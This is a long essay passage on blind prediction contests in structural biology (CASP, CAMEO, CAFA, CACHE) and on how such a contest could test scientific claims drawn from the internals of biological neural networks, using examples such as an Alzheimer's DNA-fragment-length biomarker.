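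The conclusion, drawn from only twelve targets, held in CASP16, which had 42. The best deep-learning methods were no better than traditional ones, and almost every prediction was poor when no related structure was available as a template. CASP now says that claims to have solved nucleic-acid structure with deep learning did not hold up in CASP16 or in a later challenge on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

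The errors were concentrated in particular parts of the molecule. RNA folds back on itself and forms base pairs. Standard pairs, called Watson–Crick pairs, build its double helices, while less regular pairs help hold the rest of the molecule in shape. On target R1205, the closest prediction had only two discrepancies in the standard pairs, but it missed all six irregular pairs seen in the experiment and added one that wasn't there.

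CASP's results support a firmer conclusion about deep learning for RNA than about which group was best. CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis* ranks the group Vfold first with 26.4 points, ahead of two groups with 23.1 each. For assemblies of several RNA molecules, CASP's *Multimer RNA Predictions Analysis* ranks Vfold first if scores have a floor of 0, but third if the floor is −2. Vfold combined a traditional physics-based method with AlphaFold3, so its success doesn't show that either approach is enough alone.

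The organisers suspect that the main problem is a shortage of training data. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. If they are right, the verdict could change as the data grow or as methods come to need less. *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes RNAbpFlow, a network from Virginia Tech that correctly predicted 12 of 14 RNA targets in a benchmark test, against AlphaFold3's 8. That lead could be due to chance. Even if RNAbpFlow got every target right that AlphaFold3 did, the two differed on only four, and if they were equally good, all four would go to RNAbpFlow one time in sixteen. Its developers planned to enter CASP17.

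### What the structure providers thought

The laboratories that solved the RNA structures have also reviewed the predictions. They know what each molecule does and which part of it matters, so they can notice errors that barely affect the score.

After the 2022 round, they found that each of the ten RNA-only targets had at least one prediction with roughly the right overall arrangement. In one case, a prediction helped the experimentalists solve the structure from their X-ray data. But they asked for more accurate local interactions and more attention to experimental conditions, such as whether copies of the molecule had joined together. They considered complexes of RNA and protein the biggest remaining problem.

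Their review of the 2024 round was more critical. In *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers*, Kretsch, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) found that predictions had reasonable overall folds for some complicated RNAs but were often inaccurate in the regions that matter most for function. The active site of an RNA enzyme, where the chemical reaction happens, depends on the bends and irregular base pairs that predictors tend to miss. Predictions were also poor where RNA meets proteins, drugs or other nucleic acids.

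This is partly due to averaging. Suppose an RNA has 200 units, called nucleotides, and ten of them form its active site. If a prediction places the other 190 perfectly and those ten badly, it could still score about 95 out of 100. A biologist who wants to know how the enzyme works would have little use for that prediction.

### Drug-like molecules

CASP16 was the first round to include unpublished data from pharmaceutical companies. Roche and Idorsia provided 228 complexes, each a small, drug-like molecule bound to one of four proteins. Entrants had to predict where each molecule binds to the protein and, for some molecules, how strongly.

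Researchers usually count a predicted position as correct if its error is below 2.5 ångströms. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the organisers doubt that this is accurate enough for a chemist deciding which compound to make next, and suggest 1 ångström instead. AlphaFold3, which they ran as a control, beat every entrant. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, so about half its predictions met the stricter standard. Some of the rest were far off and raised the average error to nearly 2 ångströms, but for almost every target at least one group submitted an accurate prediction.

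The test was fairly easy. All four proteins are well-known drug targets, and the Protein Data Bank already held structures of them with other molecules attached, some of which shared fragments with the new compounds. The organisers cite a separate study in which such methods were far less accurate on unfamiliar complexes. CASP16 had only one target of that sort, and one group predicted it correctly. CASP16 therefore showed that deep learning can help refine a known type of drug, but it provided little evidence about finding a new type.

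Predictions of binding strength did much worse. The assessors compared the predicted and measured order of the compounds with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of compounds and check whether the prediction puts the stronger binder first. If C pairs are in the right order and D in the wrong order, and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a completely reversed one, and about 0 for random guesses. For example, four compounds make six pairs. If the measured order is A, B, C, D and the predicted order is B, A, C, D, only the pair A and B is wrong, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. In CASP16, tau was 0.42. If there were no ties, the predictions put about 71 per cent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

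The organisers then ran a second stage to test whether errors in the predicted structures were to blame. They gave entrants the experimental structures and asked them to predict the binding strengths again, but the predictions did not improve. The main difficulty therefore seems to be predicting binding strength from a structure, and better structures alone are unlikely to fix it.

### Where the format struggled

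Many proteins and RNAs switch between shapes as they work. CASP16 had ten targets with several distinct shapes, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. They saw only one reasonably accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape. It was for a porin, a barrel-shaped protein that forms a pore in a membrane, and in the predicted shape strands of the barrel bend inwards to touch a bound molecule.

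Ten targets were too few for firm conclusions, and more would not have removed the other difficulties. All five partial successes had related structures in the public archive, which for the porin included structures of distant relatives in the same bent state. An entrant might have worked out how the protein moves, or its network might have reproduced a shape from its training data. Researchers already disagree about whether these methods succeed only on shapes in their training data, and the CASP16 results could not settle the question.

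The experiments were also incomplete. A laboratory may capture only two of the five shapes a molecule can take. If an entrant correctly predicts one of the other three, the assessors have nothing to compare it with and will probably mark it wrong. Single proteins with one stable shape seldom cause this problem, which is one reason CASP's verdicts on them are so clear.

Another target was a short, flexible linker between two parts of a bacterial protein. It has no fixed shape, so entrants could submit up to 1,000 shapes and say how common each one was. For each of the 35 submissions, the assessors calculated the expected X-ray scattering data, which reflect the molecule's overall size and shape, and the expected NMR data, which reflect how its parts are oriented. No submission came close to matching both sets of measured data. The entries that fitted the X-ray data best did not rank highly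 on the NMR data, so an assessor with only one of the experiments could have picked the wrong winner.

A test on the water and ions around an RNA enzyme dealt with experimental uncertainty more directly. Two independent studies had measured the same enzyme, so the assessors could use the agreement between the experiments as an upper limit for the predictions. The 18 submissions fell well below it. The assessors could not attribute the whole gap to bad predictions, because the exact composition of the solution, the motion of the RNA and radiation damage could all have contributed. In most other categories, CASP has no such repeat measurement and has to infer the limit.

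### The 2026 round

CASP described the 2024 results as a performance plateau, so the CASP17 categories favour unsolved problems. CASP counted 9,743 submissions for RNA, one of these harder areas, compared with only 3,371 for single-protein structure.

Mao and Yang report that the winning team, from Nankai and Tianjin, used its own system, EnsembleFold. The system gathers additional evolutionary information about a target, runs several prediction programs in parallel, and then chooses among the candidate structures. Besides its first places in single proteins and complexes, the team came first in immune complexes, in complexes of proteins and nucleic acids (among servers), and in several tasks on estimating accuracy.

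This fits the pattern from 2024, when somebody usually had a good answer but no single method had it every time. A team that runs many methods and chooses well should therefore come out ahead. But a first place doesn't show that the field has left the plateau. Mao and Yang report ranks without scores, and a team can win the immune-complex category while getting most of the complexes wrong. Judging progress would require the raw scores and some allowance for CASP17's harder targets.

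Claims of progress outside CASP are common. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that many developers, mostly companies, had claimed to match or beat AlphaFold3, and that a substantial share of their programs did worse under independent scrutiny. Tamarind's own tests supported recent claims for three programs, ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, but the company has a commercial interest in prediction software. In any test on published structures, a network may also have been trained on the answers. Miao (2026), in a talk on RNA-Puzzles, called such leakage a real risk of the AI era and proposed separating targets that resemble known structures from those that don't. A blind round prevents direct leakage, since nobody can train on a structure that is still private, but a closely related structure may be public.

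### Right answers and the reasons for them

In November 2020, CASP's assessors established that AlphaFold2's predictions were accurate, about seven months before DeepMind published a full account of the method. They needed only the predicted and experimental coordinates. Scoring this way lets entrants with completely different methods compete on equal terms, but it also means that a good score gives little information about how a method succeeds.

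The organisers are therefore cautious in their explanations. They think the leading server of 2024 did slightly better than AlphaFold3 because it handled sequence alignments more thoroughly. They suggest that AlphaFold3 may do better than AlphaFold2 on some viral proteins because it depends less on such alignments. One group did unusually well on antibodies by combining physics-based calculations with many runs of AlphaFold, but the organisers could not tell how much the physics had contributed. All three explanations are reasonable, but the groups differed in several ways at once, and the ranking cannot show which differences mattered.

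CASP can test an explanation when the organizers change one thing and ask for the predictions again, as they did with binding strength. Even then, the test shows how entrants respond to new information, without examining what a network has learned internally.

If a researcher studied AlphaFold2's weights and claimed to have found a new rule about how proteins fold, AlphaFold2's victory in 2020 would not be evidence for the rule. The network might predict structures just as well by using a different rule or by relying on similarities to thousands of proteins in its training data. Its GDT_TS scores would stay the same even if the rule turned out to be false. A contest for such claims would have to score a prediction that follows from the rule and could be wrong even when the network's predictions are right.

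## Deciding which claims from network internals to admit

In January 2026, Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, and Prima Mente, which builds neural networks for biology, published the kind of claim such a contest would have to judge. They examined a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood and concluded that it relies mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments. They then tested whether fragment length alone could identify patients. Other teams have tested claims from networks by silencing genes, editing DNA or recording from animals' brains, and some have tested them only on another network.

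### Alzheimer's disease and DNA fragment length

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates in short pieces called cell-free DNA. Many pieces carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained a series of networks called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, with each token standing for one DNA letter or a methyl group. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the largest network has 7 billion parameters and that the training data are proprietary.

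To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier that combines what Pleiades computes about each of a person's fragments. The company trained the classifier on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The patients and the healthy controls were similar in age and sex.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies then examined the internals of Pleiades. Probes on its last layer recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. To find out what information the classifier used, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied gradient attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if a feature became slightly more or less active. Nine features accounted for most of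 the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

So far this is a claim about the model, and the evidence for it is good but incomplete. A feature that correlates with fragment length may also reflect something else that varies with length. Methylation is an obvious candidate, since fragments with less of it are generally shorter, according to the review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

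For the claim about the world, the team built a much simpler classifier instead of using Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They chose the length ranges with help from Pleiades, because its representation of length bends distinctively near 147 and 167 DNA letters. Biologists know both numbers well. A stretch of 147 letters wraps around a nucleosome, the protein spool that packs DNA into cells, and 167 letters include the stretch that links it to the next spool. The team resampled the training group 100 times, kept the 11 candidates that proved useful in at least 90 of the resamples, and combined them in a weighted sum.

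They tested this classifier on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, and it had an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of all possible pairs of one patient and one control in which the classifier gives the patient the higher score, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. If the 25 people had been 12 patients and 13 controls (an invented split), there would have been 156 pairs, and a score of 0.78 would mean that about 122 were in the right order.

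The 95 per cent interval around that score runs from 0.56, hardly better than guessing, to 0.95, which would be excellent. So the test gives some evidence that the signal exists but very little about how strong it is. The team also used the same selection procedure to build classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

| Measures in the classifier | AUROC in OPTIMA | 95% interval |
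|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalizes to new patients better than the biomarkers others had proposed. The scores suggest this, but their intervals overlap a lot. Since all six classifiers were tested on the same 25 people, an interval for the difference between two classifiers' scores would have been more informative.

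The team also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it had an AUROC of 0.51, and took this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. It might be, but the classifier could also have failed because the Parkinson's samples were collected or processed differently. The team could check by including some Alzheimer's patients in the same dataset and seeing whether the classifier recognised them.

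The OPTIMA samples were new to the classifier, but the test was not a blind prediction in CASP's sense. The companies that found the features also chose the measures, built the classifiers and ran the test on people whose diagnoses already existed. Goodfire doesn't mention blinding or a plan registered in advance. It calls the work an early proof of concept and warns that the sample is small and comes from a limited population. It also acknowledges that fragment length might predict the diagnosis because of how the samples were collected, and that establishing a biological mechanism would take experiments.

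That warning deserves to be taken seriously because fragment lengths change easily. According to Liu and colleagues, they can change with the type of collection tube, the delay before a laboratory separates the plasma, and the preparation for sequencing. They also change after a meal. People have a larger share of short fragments in their blood half an hour after eating, but the trend has reversed by two hours. If a clinic drew patients' blood after lunch and healthy volunteers' blood before breakfast, a classifier could separate the two groups without detecting any disease.

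The team tried to limit such effects by ranking the 354 regions against one another within each person. Anything that shortens all of a person's fragments equally leaves the ranks unchanged. A disturbance that affects some regions more than others would still change the ranks, and a delay in processing may do this because it adds DNA from white blood cells.

The ranking also changes what the claim means, because the classifier uses only which regions have relatively short fragments, not whether a person's fragments are short overall. "Fragment length reveals Alzheimer's" could describe a prediction from either, but the OPTIMA result supports only prediction from the regional pattern.

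### Was the claim new, and has anyone confirmed it?

A contest would have to reject the claim that cell-free DNA fragment lengths differ in Alzheimer's, because that has already been reported, but it could still admit a prediction about 11 particular measures in particular regions. Goodfire wrote that nobody had systematically applied fragment patterns to Alzheimer's, and cited two reviews. One of them, *The Potential of cfDNA as Biomarker*, has a section on Alzheimer's that covers the amount of DNA, its methylation and a known risk gene, but not fragment length. However, Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory study that had already found a difference. Alzheimer's patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people, but less of it at two common lengths, around 166 and 500 letters.

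Larger studies of fragmentation have since appeared. Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, sequenced samples from 1,576 people, including some with neurodegenerative disease, and found changes across a range of illnesses. Inside Precision Medicine reports that the team is at Johns Hopkins University. A dataset description in a European archive, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, probably belongs to the same project, because two of its cohorts nearly match the paper's in size. It reports that fragmentation analyses detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 people, but gives no accuracy figure.

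These studies make a link between fragmentation and Alzheimer's more believable, but they also call for a stricter test of the claim. If many illnesses alter the fragments, organisers would need a comparison group that includes older people with other common diseases as well as healthy ones. And since other researchers arrived at the subject without examining the internals of Pleiades, interpretability would not automatically deserve credit for a successful prediction.

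In January, Goodfire said that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but no result seems to have been published by early December 2026. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, a page for potential customers, describes the finding as validated on an independent cohort, apparently the 25 people in OPTIMA.

Pleiades is also part of SANDBOX, a clinical study that the biotechnology news outlet GEN reported was running at 15 British sites. NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page, however, listed its site as still in setup, with a start date of September 2026. The Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* summary describes a three-year pilot that combines blood markers, online cognitive tests and AI to help memory clinics decide whom to see first. The study might eventually supply suitable blood samples, but its summary mentions no separate test of fragment length,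 so a good result for the whole pathway would not show whether the claim is true.

### Claims tested in the laboratory

Gene regulation offers a cleaner test, because a biologist can silence one gene and measure what happens to the others. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in individual cells. He removed sparse-autoencoder features one at a time and recorded how downstream features responded, which gave 96,892 effects. He then compared the implied effects between genes with data from CRISPR interference, which silences chosen genes, and the direction matched 56.4 per cent of the time.

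Guessing would get 50 per cent if increases and decreases were equally common. If 60 per cent of the real changes were decreases, always answering "decrease" would beat the network. Kendiukhov concludes that the networks encode which genes tend to be active together, but not which genes control which.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that between 29 and 59 per cent of the features matched categories in standard biological databases. Yet even a control with several tissues gave a positive result for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. An assessor who judged the features by their labels would have greatly overestimated what they could predict.

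Rules taken from BPNet, a network that predicts where certain proteins attach to DNA in mouse stem cells, did better. In 2021 its developers reported that one of these proteins, Nanog, tends to bind at sites spaced according to the turns of the DNA helix, and that some proteins help others to bind without getting the same help in return. When they edited single DNA letters in the genome and measured binding again, the results supported the one-way help. The developers chose and ran the test themselves, but it produced new data that could have contradicted the rule.

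Researchers have run similar tests on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images. In 2019 a team trained a network to predict how neurons in mice respond to pictures, then used it to synthesise the image that should excite each neuron most. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded more strongly than to control images. The synthesised images differed from the striped patches that textbooks described as the ideal stimulus for this area.

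Unlike the BPNet experiment, the mouse experiment would make a weak contest entry, because anyone can search for an image that maximises a network's output without understanding how the network works. An admissible entry would need to state a rule about the neuron, such as that it responds more strongly to corners than to straight edges, and include new images chosen to test that rule.

Researchers extracted chess concepts from the internals of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and found positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions and afterwards solved more of the puzzles. This is good evidence that people can learn from a network. But AlphaZero supplied the answers to the puzzles, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. A contest would need to test whether applying the concepts helps players win games.

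### Claims that never leave the computer

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used digital twins, which are networks that imitate real neurons, in this case 438 in area V1 of the monkey visual cortex and 205 in area V4. For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million images through the twin and kept the 15 with the highest predicted response. A language model described those images in words and condensed the descriptions into a hypothesis, for example that the neuron responds to glossy, eye-like shapes. An image generator then made new pictures from the hypothesis, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

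For 96.1 per cent of the neurons in V4, the best new picture drew a stronger response than 95 per cent of natural images. The team had rotated, shifted and resized each picture to get the strongest response, which would improve the score of almost any picture. So they gave random images the same treatment, and those reached that level for only 8.8 per cent of the neurons. A contest could copy this well-designed baseline. The results were weakest for hypotheses about what suppresses neurons in V1, which worked for 56.6 per cent of the neurons, against 23.5 per cent for random images.

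However, no monkey saw the new pictures. Lad and colleagues used the same twin to choose the images behind each hypothesis and to test the hypothesis. If the twin wrongly responds to a background texture, the texture goes into the description and then into the new pictures, and the twin's response to them appears to confirm the description. They acknowledge that they tested on the twin, and report that their descriptions revealed no qualitatively new kinds of preference. Their method did recover the known preferences of V1 neurons without any built-in knowledge of them, which is a useful check on it. A contest should treat the descriptions as candidates for an animal experiment.

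The same applies to *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*. Researchers strengthened or removed features in a network that generates protein sequences, and this increased the predicted activity of the resulting enzymes. To enter a contest, the team would have to predict the activity that a laboratory will measure.

Claims about databases lie in between. *InterPLM* (2024), a study of features in a protein network, suggests that such networks may use patterns people have missed, and it also looked for labels missing from protein databases. Suppose a feature is active on almost every protein that a database labels as binding zinc, and on one protein without the label. The obvious prediction is that this protein binds zinc too. If a curator later adds the label because the sequence resembles known zinc-binding proteins, the confirmation may rest on the same resemblance the network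 picked up. Organisers should accept the prediction only if someone is going to measure the binding.

### Set questions or entrants' own claims

A contest's organisers could set the questions, as CASP does, by publishing a list of planned experiments and having every entrant predict the outcomes. Or they could let entrants submit their own claims and arrange a test for each.

Gene silencing suits a contest in which the organisers set the questions. Suppose a laboratory plans to silence 200 genes and measure 50 others each time. Organisers could publish the list of genes and ask each entrant for 10,000 predictions of "up", "down" or "no change". All entrants would face the same easy and hard cases, organisers could score simple baselines on the same questions, and one set of experiments would test everyone's predictions. If one silencing experiment failed, the contest would lose only 50 of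 the 10,000 questions.

But organisers can set questions only about things they have thought of. The Goodfire team expected methylation to be the main signal of Alzheimer's. Organisers with the same expectation would have asked 354 questions about methylation and none about fragment length. Set questions also give entrants little reason to look inside a network, since they can just submit its output.

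Letting entrants submit their own claims leaves room for surprises but makes almost every other part of the competition harder. Each claim may need its own experiment, and organisers can afford only a few, so whoever chooses which claims to test will strongly influence the result. Entrants can lower their risk of being wrong by submitting claims that specialists already believe. Scores are also hard to compare. It isn't obvious whether an entrant who correctly predicts an AUROC of 0.75 in a blood test has done better or worse than one who correctly predicts the effect of a single edit to mouse DNA.

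A new contest would do best to start with set questions and reserve a small part of its budget for entrants' own claims. It could make those claims comparable by turning each into a set question. Before the test, the other entrants and a few outside specialists would see the predicted measurement, without the argument for it, and say how likely they think it is. A correct prediction adds little if the specialists gave it a 95 per cent chance, but if they gave it 15 per cent, the entrant has probably found something the specialists did not know. A single success could still be luck, so organisers would need to look at an entrant's record over several claims.

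### What an entry must state

The table shows how the fragment-length claim might look as an entry. The numbers in the last four rows are invented.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim about the model | The Alzheimer's classifier built on Pleiades relies mainly on fragment length |
| Evidence for it | Nine features account for most of its performance, and all of them track length |
| Claim about the world | Alzheimer's changes the relative lengths of DNA fragments from certain regions of the genome |
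| Measurement | The 11 published measures, combined with fixed weights, in blood from a new group of patients and controls |
| Direction and size | Patients score higher than controls, with an AUROC of about 0.75 |
| Probability | 70 per cent that the AUROC will be at least 0.65 |
| Failure | An AUROC below 0.65 |
| No result | More than a fifth of the samples are unusable, or the diagnoses become public before the deadline |

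The first two rows let assessors check whether the entry came from the network. For set questions, entrants could describe the evidence once for a whole batch of predictions. The evidence should include an intervention where possible. In this example, the entrant could remove the nine features and report how far the classifier's accuracy falls, then compare that with the fall from removing nine equally active features that don't track length.

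An entrant must also explain how the claim about the world leads to the measurement. This step can go wrong with the gene networks. If a network has learned only that genes A and B tend to be active together, silencing A may not reduce B, because a third gene may control both. If the entrant writes the step down, an assessor could notice the gap before anyone pays for the experiment.

The measurement must be defined precisely enough for a stranger to carry out. "Fragment length" is too vague, since it could mean overall length or the ranking of regions, and the two could give different answers. The entry should specify the formula, cut-offs and code. It should also state the conditions under which the claim holds, including how to collect and store the blood, so that an entrant whose prediction fails cannot blame how the samples were handled.

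A claim has to state a direction, because otherwise an entrant could claim success whether patients' fragments turned out shorter or longer. It also has to state the size of the difference, because almost any two groups of people differ slightly, and a large enough study will detect a difference too small to be useful for diagnosis. In a small study, a true claim can miss its threshold by chance, so organisers have to settle the number of patients before they agree on what counts as failure.

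If entrants state a probability for each claim, a researcher who thinks a surprising idea has a 30 per cent chance of being right can enter it at 30 per cent instead of overselling it or keeping quiet. The row for "no result" serves the same purpose as cancelling a target in CASP. Organisers should agree on it in advance, because an entrant who is losing will be tempted to find fault with the samples.

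Entrants should also list the data that trained the network, the earlier studies they know of, and the number of features and hypotheses they examined before choosing the claim. In the Alzheimer's case, that list would have included the exploratory study of fragment lengths and all 2,478 candidate measures. Organisers can't fully verify such a list, so they should limit how many claims each group may enter, much as CASP limits entries from one laboratory.

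## Obtaining results that no entrant has seen

A blind contest can run only as often as someone produces results that are not yet public, and it needs many of them. Suppose an entrant who has learned something real from a network predicts whether measurements will go up or down, and is right 60 per cent of the time. After 20 tests the entrant will typically have 12 right, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well one time in four. After 100 tests the entrant will have about 60 right, and a coin-tosser would do at least that well less than 3 per cent of the time. An entrant who is right 56.4 per cent of the time, as Kendiukhov's gene networks were, would need about 240 tests to be distinguished as clearly from a coin-tosser.

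Organisers can borrow results that laboratories have not yet published, wait for other scientists to produce new ones, or pay for experiments themselves.

### Borrowing unpublished results

CASP gets its answers from laboratories that were going to do the experiments anyway and can easily keep the results private for a few more weeks. In 2024 each participating laboratory supplied fewer than two targets on average. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, 48 of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, 49 from cryo-electron microscopy and two from NMR, and the last two targets were flexible molecules with no atomic coordinates. CASP doesn't control what the laboratories study or when they finish, so some structures arrive too late to use.

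Few other fields could copy this directly. Structural biologists produce the same kind of result, in the same file format, and deposit it in the same archive. The organisers of a contest on claims about tumours or neurons would have to persuade laboratories one at a time to contribute results, and then work out how to compare their measurements.

Drug companies can supply many results at once, but the results tend to be similar. Of the 228 complexes that Roche and Idorsia gave CASP16, 189 involved a single protein, autotaxin. Another 20 involved a viral protein called Mpro, 17 involved chymase and two involved cathepsin G. A method that suited autotaxin would have looked good on 83 per cent of the set. Because the set covers only four proteins, it provides closer to four tests than 228 of a claim about how drugs bind to proteins in general.

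Public research projects also produce data in bulk. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached, about three times as many as CASP16 had. The project published them for testing prediction programs, but a network trained after the release may have had the answers in its training data. If a project of this size first published only the proteins and compounds, and held the structures back for three months, it could run a large blind test at almost no extra cost. *A computational community blind challenge on pan-coronavirus drug discovery data* (MacDermott-Opeskin and Thirukonda Subramanian Balakrishnan, 2026) reports the results of a similar open contest that coronavirus researchers have already organised, using data from drug discovery.

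CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) has the shortest delay and needs no special cooperation from laboratories. Each weekend the Protein Data Bank announces the sequences of structures that it will release the following Wednesday. CAMEO sends some of these sequences to prediction servers and scores the replies automatically once the structures are out. In one archived week, it sent out ten targets and scored 101 predicted structures. At that rate it would send out about 500 targets a year.

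A continuous contest has trouble keeping its entrants. Of the 25 servers on that week's list, 14 returned nothing. Some of the others skipped targets, which makes their averages harder to compare. A simple baseline that looks up predictions in AlphaFold's public database found seven of the ten proteins and averaged an lDDT of 87.0 on those seven. The best server that answered all ten averaged 84.0. If missing predictions count as zero, the baseline's average falls to 60.9.

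A few days is too short for a person to study each protein, so an entrant would have to turn a claim into a program. For example, a researcher might read out of a protein network a rule for identifying which parts of a sequence hold a zinc atom. The program could apply the rule to every new sequence each weekend, and many of the structures released on Wednesday would show whether the zinc was there. Some would not, because a protein can lose its zinc during purification. Organisers would need to decide beforehand how to count those cases.

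### Waiting for results to accumulate

The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) tests predictions of what proteins do. Its organisers publish a long list of protein sequences, and entrants predict each protein's functions using terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary. After the deadline, the organisers wait several months while biologists publish experiments and database curators record the findings. The organisers then score the predictions for the proteins that have gained new experimental evidence.

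The method costs little and can cover a huge number of predictions, but most of them go unscored. The first round, which began in 2010, listed 48,298 proteins. About eleven months after the deadline, the organisers could score predictions for 866 of them, less than 2 per cent.

Those 866 were not a random sample, because biologists prefer to study proteins that already seem important, such as those linked to human diseases. A single large experiment can also add the same kind of label to hundreds of proteins at once. An entrant who guesses what biologists will study next can therefore do well without knowing much about the other 98 per cent.

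An assessor also can't easily tell a wrong prediction from an untested one, because curators seldom record that a protein failed to do something. For example, an entrant might predict that 100 proteins bind zinc and be right about 60 of them. If laboratories test only ten and publish the six that bind zinc, the database will contain evidence for only six of the predictions. An assessor who counts the other 94 as wrong will report a success rate of 6 per cent, when the true rate is 60 per cent.

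A new database entry is not always a new discovery, because a curator may take a year to reach a paper. An experiment published before the deadline can therefore enter the database after it. An entrant who had read the paper, or whose language model had access to it, would appear to have predicted the result. Organisers should use the date the experiment first became public, not the date of the database entry.

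CAFA's organisers reduced the bias in their third round by adding their own experiments. Their collaborators screened mutants covering much of the genomes of a yeast and a bacterium, for example to see which genes the organisms need to form biofilms. Such a screen gives a yes or no for every gene it includes, however obscure.

Waiting works better when somebody will record every outcome regardless of the prediction. In the prostate study by Witte and colleagues, the outcome was relapse within five years of surgery. A hospital could collect tissue images from every patient operated on this year, let entrants make predictions, and then follow all the patients. Nobody could leak the answers, because they would not exist yet. But organisers would have to wait five years for the results, and the network being tested may be obsolete by then.

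### Paying for molecules to be tested

The Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments (CACHE) is the closest existing model for a contest in which entrants make their own claims. In each challenge, the organisers name a protein, entrants propose molecules that should bind to it, and the organisers then have the molecules made and tested. In *CACHE Challenge #1*, Li, Ackloo and colleagues contrast this with several earlier drug-discovery contests, where the experimental data already existed when entrants made their predictions.

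*CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Applicants submit their methods, and each applicant scores five rival proposals without knowing whose they are. A committee reviews the ranking and invites the top 25. Each team may choose up to 100 molecules from the catalogue of Enamine, a chemical supplier. Teams with at least one promising molecule enter a second round and choose up to 50 close relatives of it. If several related molecules also bind, the first result is less likely to be a fluke. Finally, a committee of industry scientists scores the evidence.

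| CACHE challenge | Protein | Molecules tested in the first round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LRRK2, linked to Parkinson's disease | 1,955 | 73 bound in one assay; a second assay supported seven families of molecules |
| 2 | Nsp13, from the COVID-19 virus | 1,957 | 47 went on to the second round; about 0.7 per cent of all molecules held up |
| 3 | Nsp3, from the same virus | 1,739 | 28 passed and went on to the second round |
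| 4 | CBLB, a cancer drug target | 1,688 | Two clearly held up |
| 5 | MCHR1, linked to obesity | 1,455 | Nine teams' methods found convincing binders |

The success rate was 3.7 per cent by the loosest of these standards, in the first challenge, and 0.1 per cent by the strictest, in the fourth. The standards differ too much for these rates to show whether the field was getting better or worse, but rates this low do mean that each test gives little information. If 2 per cent of a team's molecules bind on average, a team that submits 100 can expect two hits, but about 13 per cent of the time it will get none by chance. According to CACHE, 13 of the 23 teams in the fourth challenge scored zero, so their scores give no basis for ranking them against each other.

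Even a hit can remain doubtful. *Cache*, a paper on one team's entry in the first challenge, reports a single hit in the first round and four more potential binders in the second. A different assay partly supported only one of them.

The two virus challenges show how much can depend on the choice of assay. In the second challenge, the organisers measured binding directly and tested whether each molecule stopped the protein from working. CACHE reports very little correlation between the two results, so the organisers used only the binding assay to choose molecules for the next round. In the third, Herasymenko and colleagues saw 44 molecules attached to the protein in crystals, but only 22 had shown clear binding in the main assay. Later tests confirmed three of the others, but too late for them to enter the second round. An entrant in a contest on network internals could face the same problem,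 which is another reason to fix the exact measurement in advance.

Surprising claims also failed more often. The third challenge asked for molecules unlike the known ones, and more than 85 per cent of the entries were. Yet 27 of the 28 that passed the first round contained a well-known structure that imitates part of the protein's natural partner. Organisers who want new hypotheses from networks should expect most of the really new ones to fail, and plan enough tests for a few to succeed.

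Because each team picks its own molecules, one team may have chosen easier ones. CACHE deals with this by pooling everyone's molecules, hiding the results, and asking all the teams to pick the active ones from the same list. In the fourth challenge, the organisers abandoned the exercise because the list of 1,688 contained only three active molecules, one of them doubtful. In the fifth, CACHE gave each team all 1,455 molecules, asked for up to 100 picks, and used the results as one of three measures of success. A contest on network internals could pool its entrants' claims in the same way if enough of them turn out to be true.

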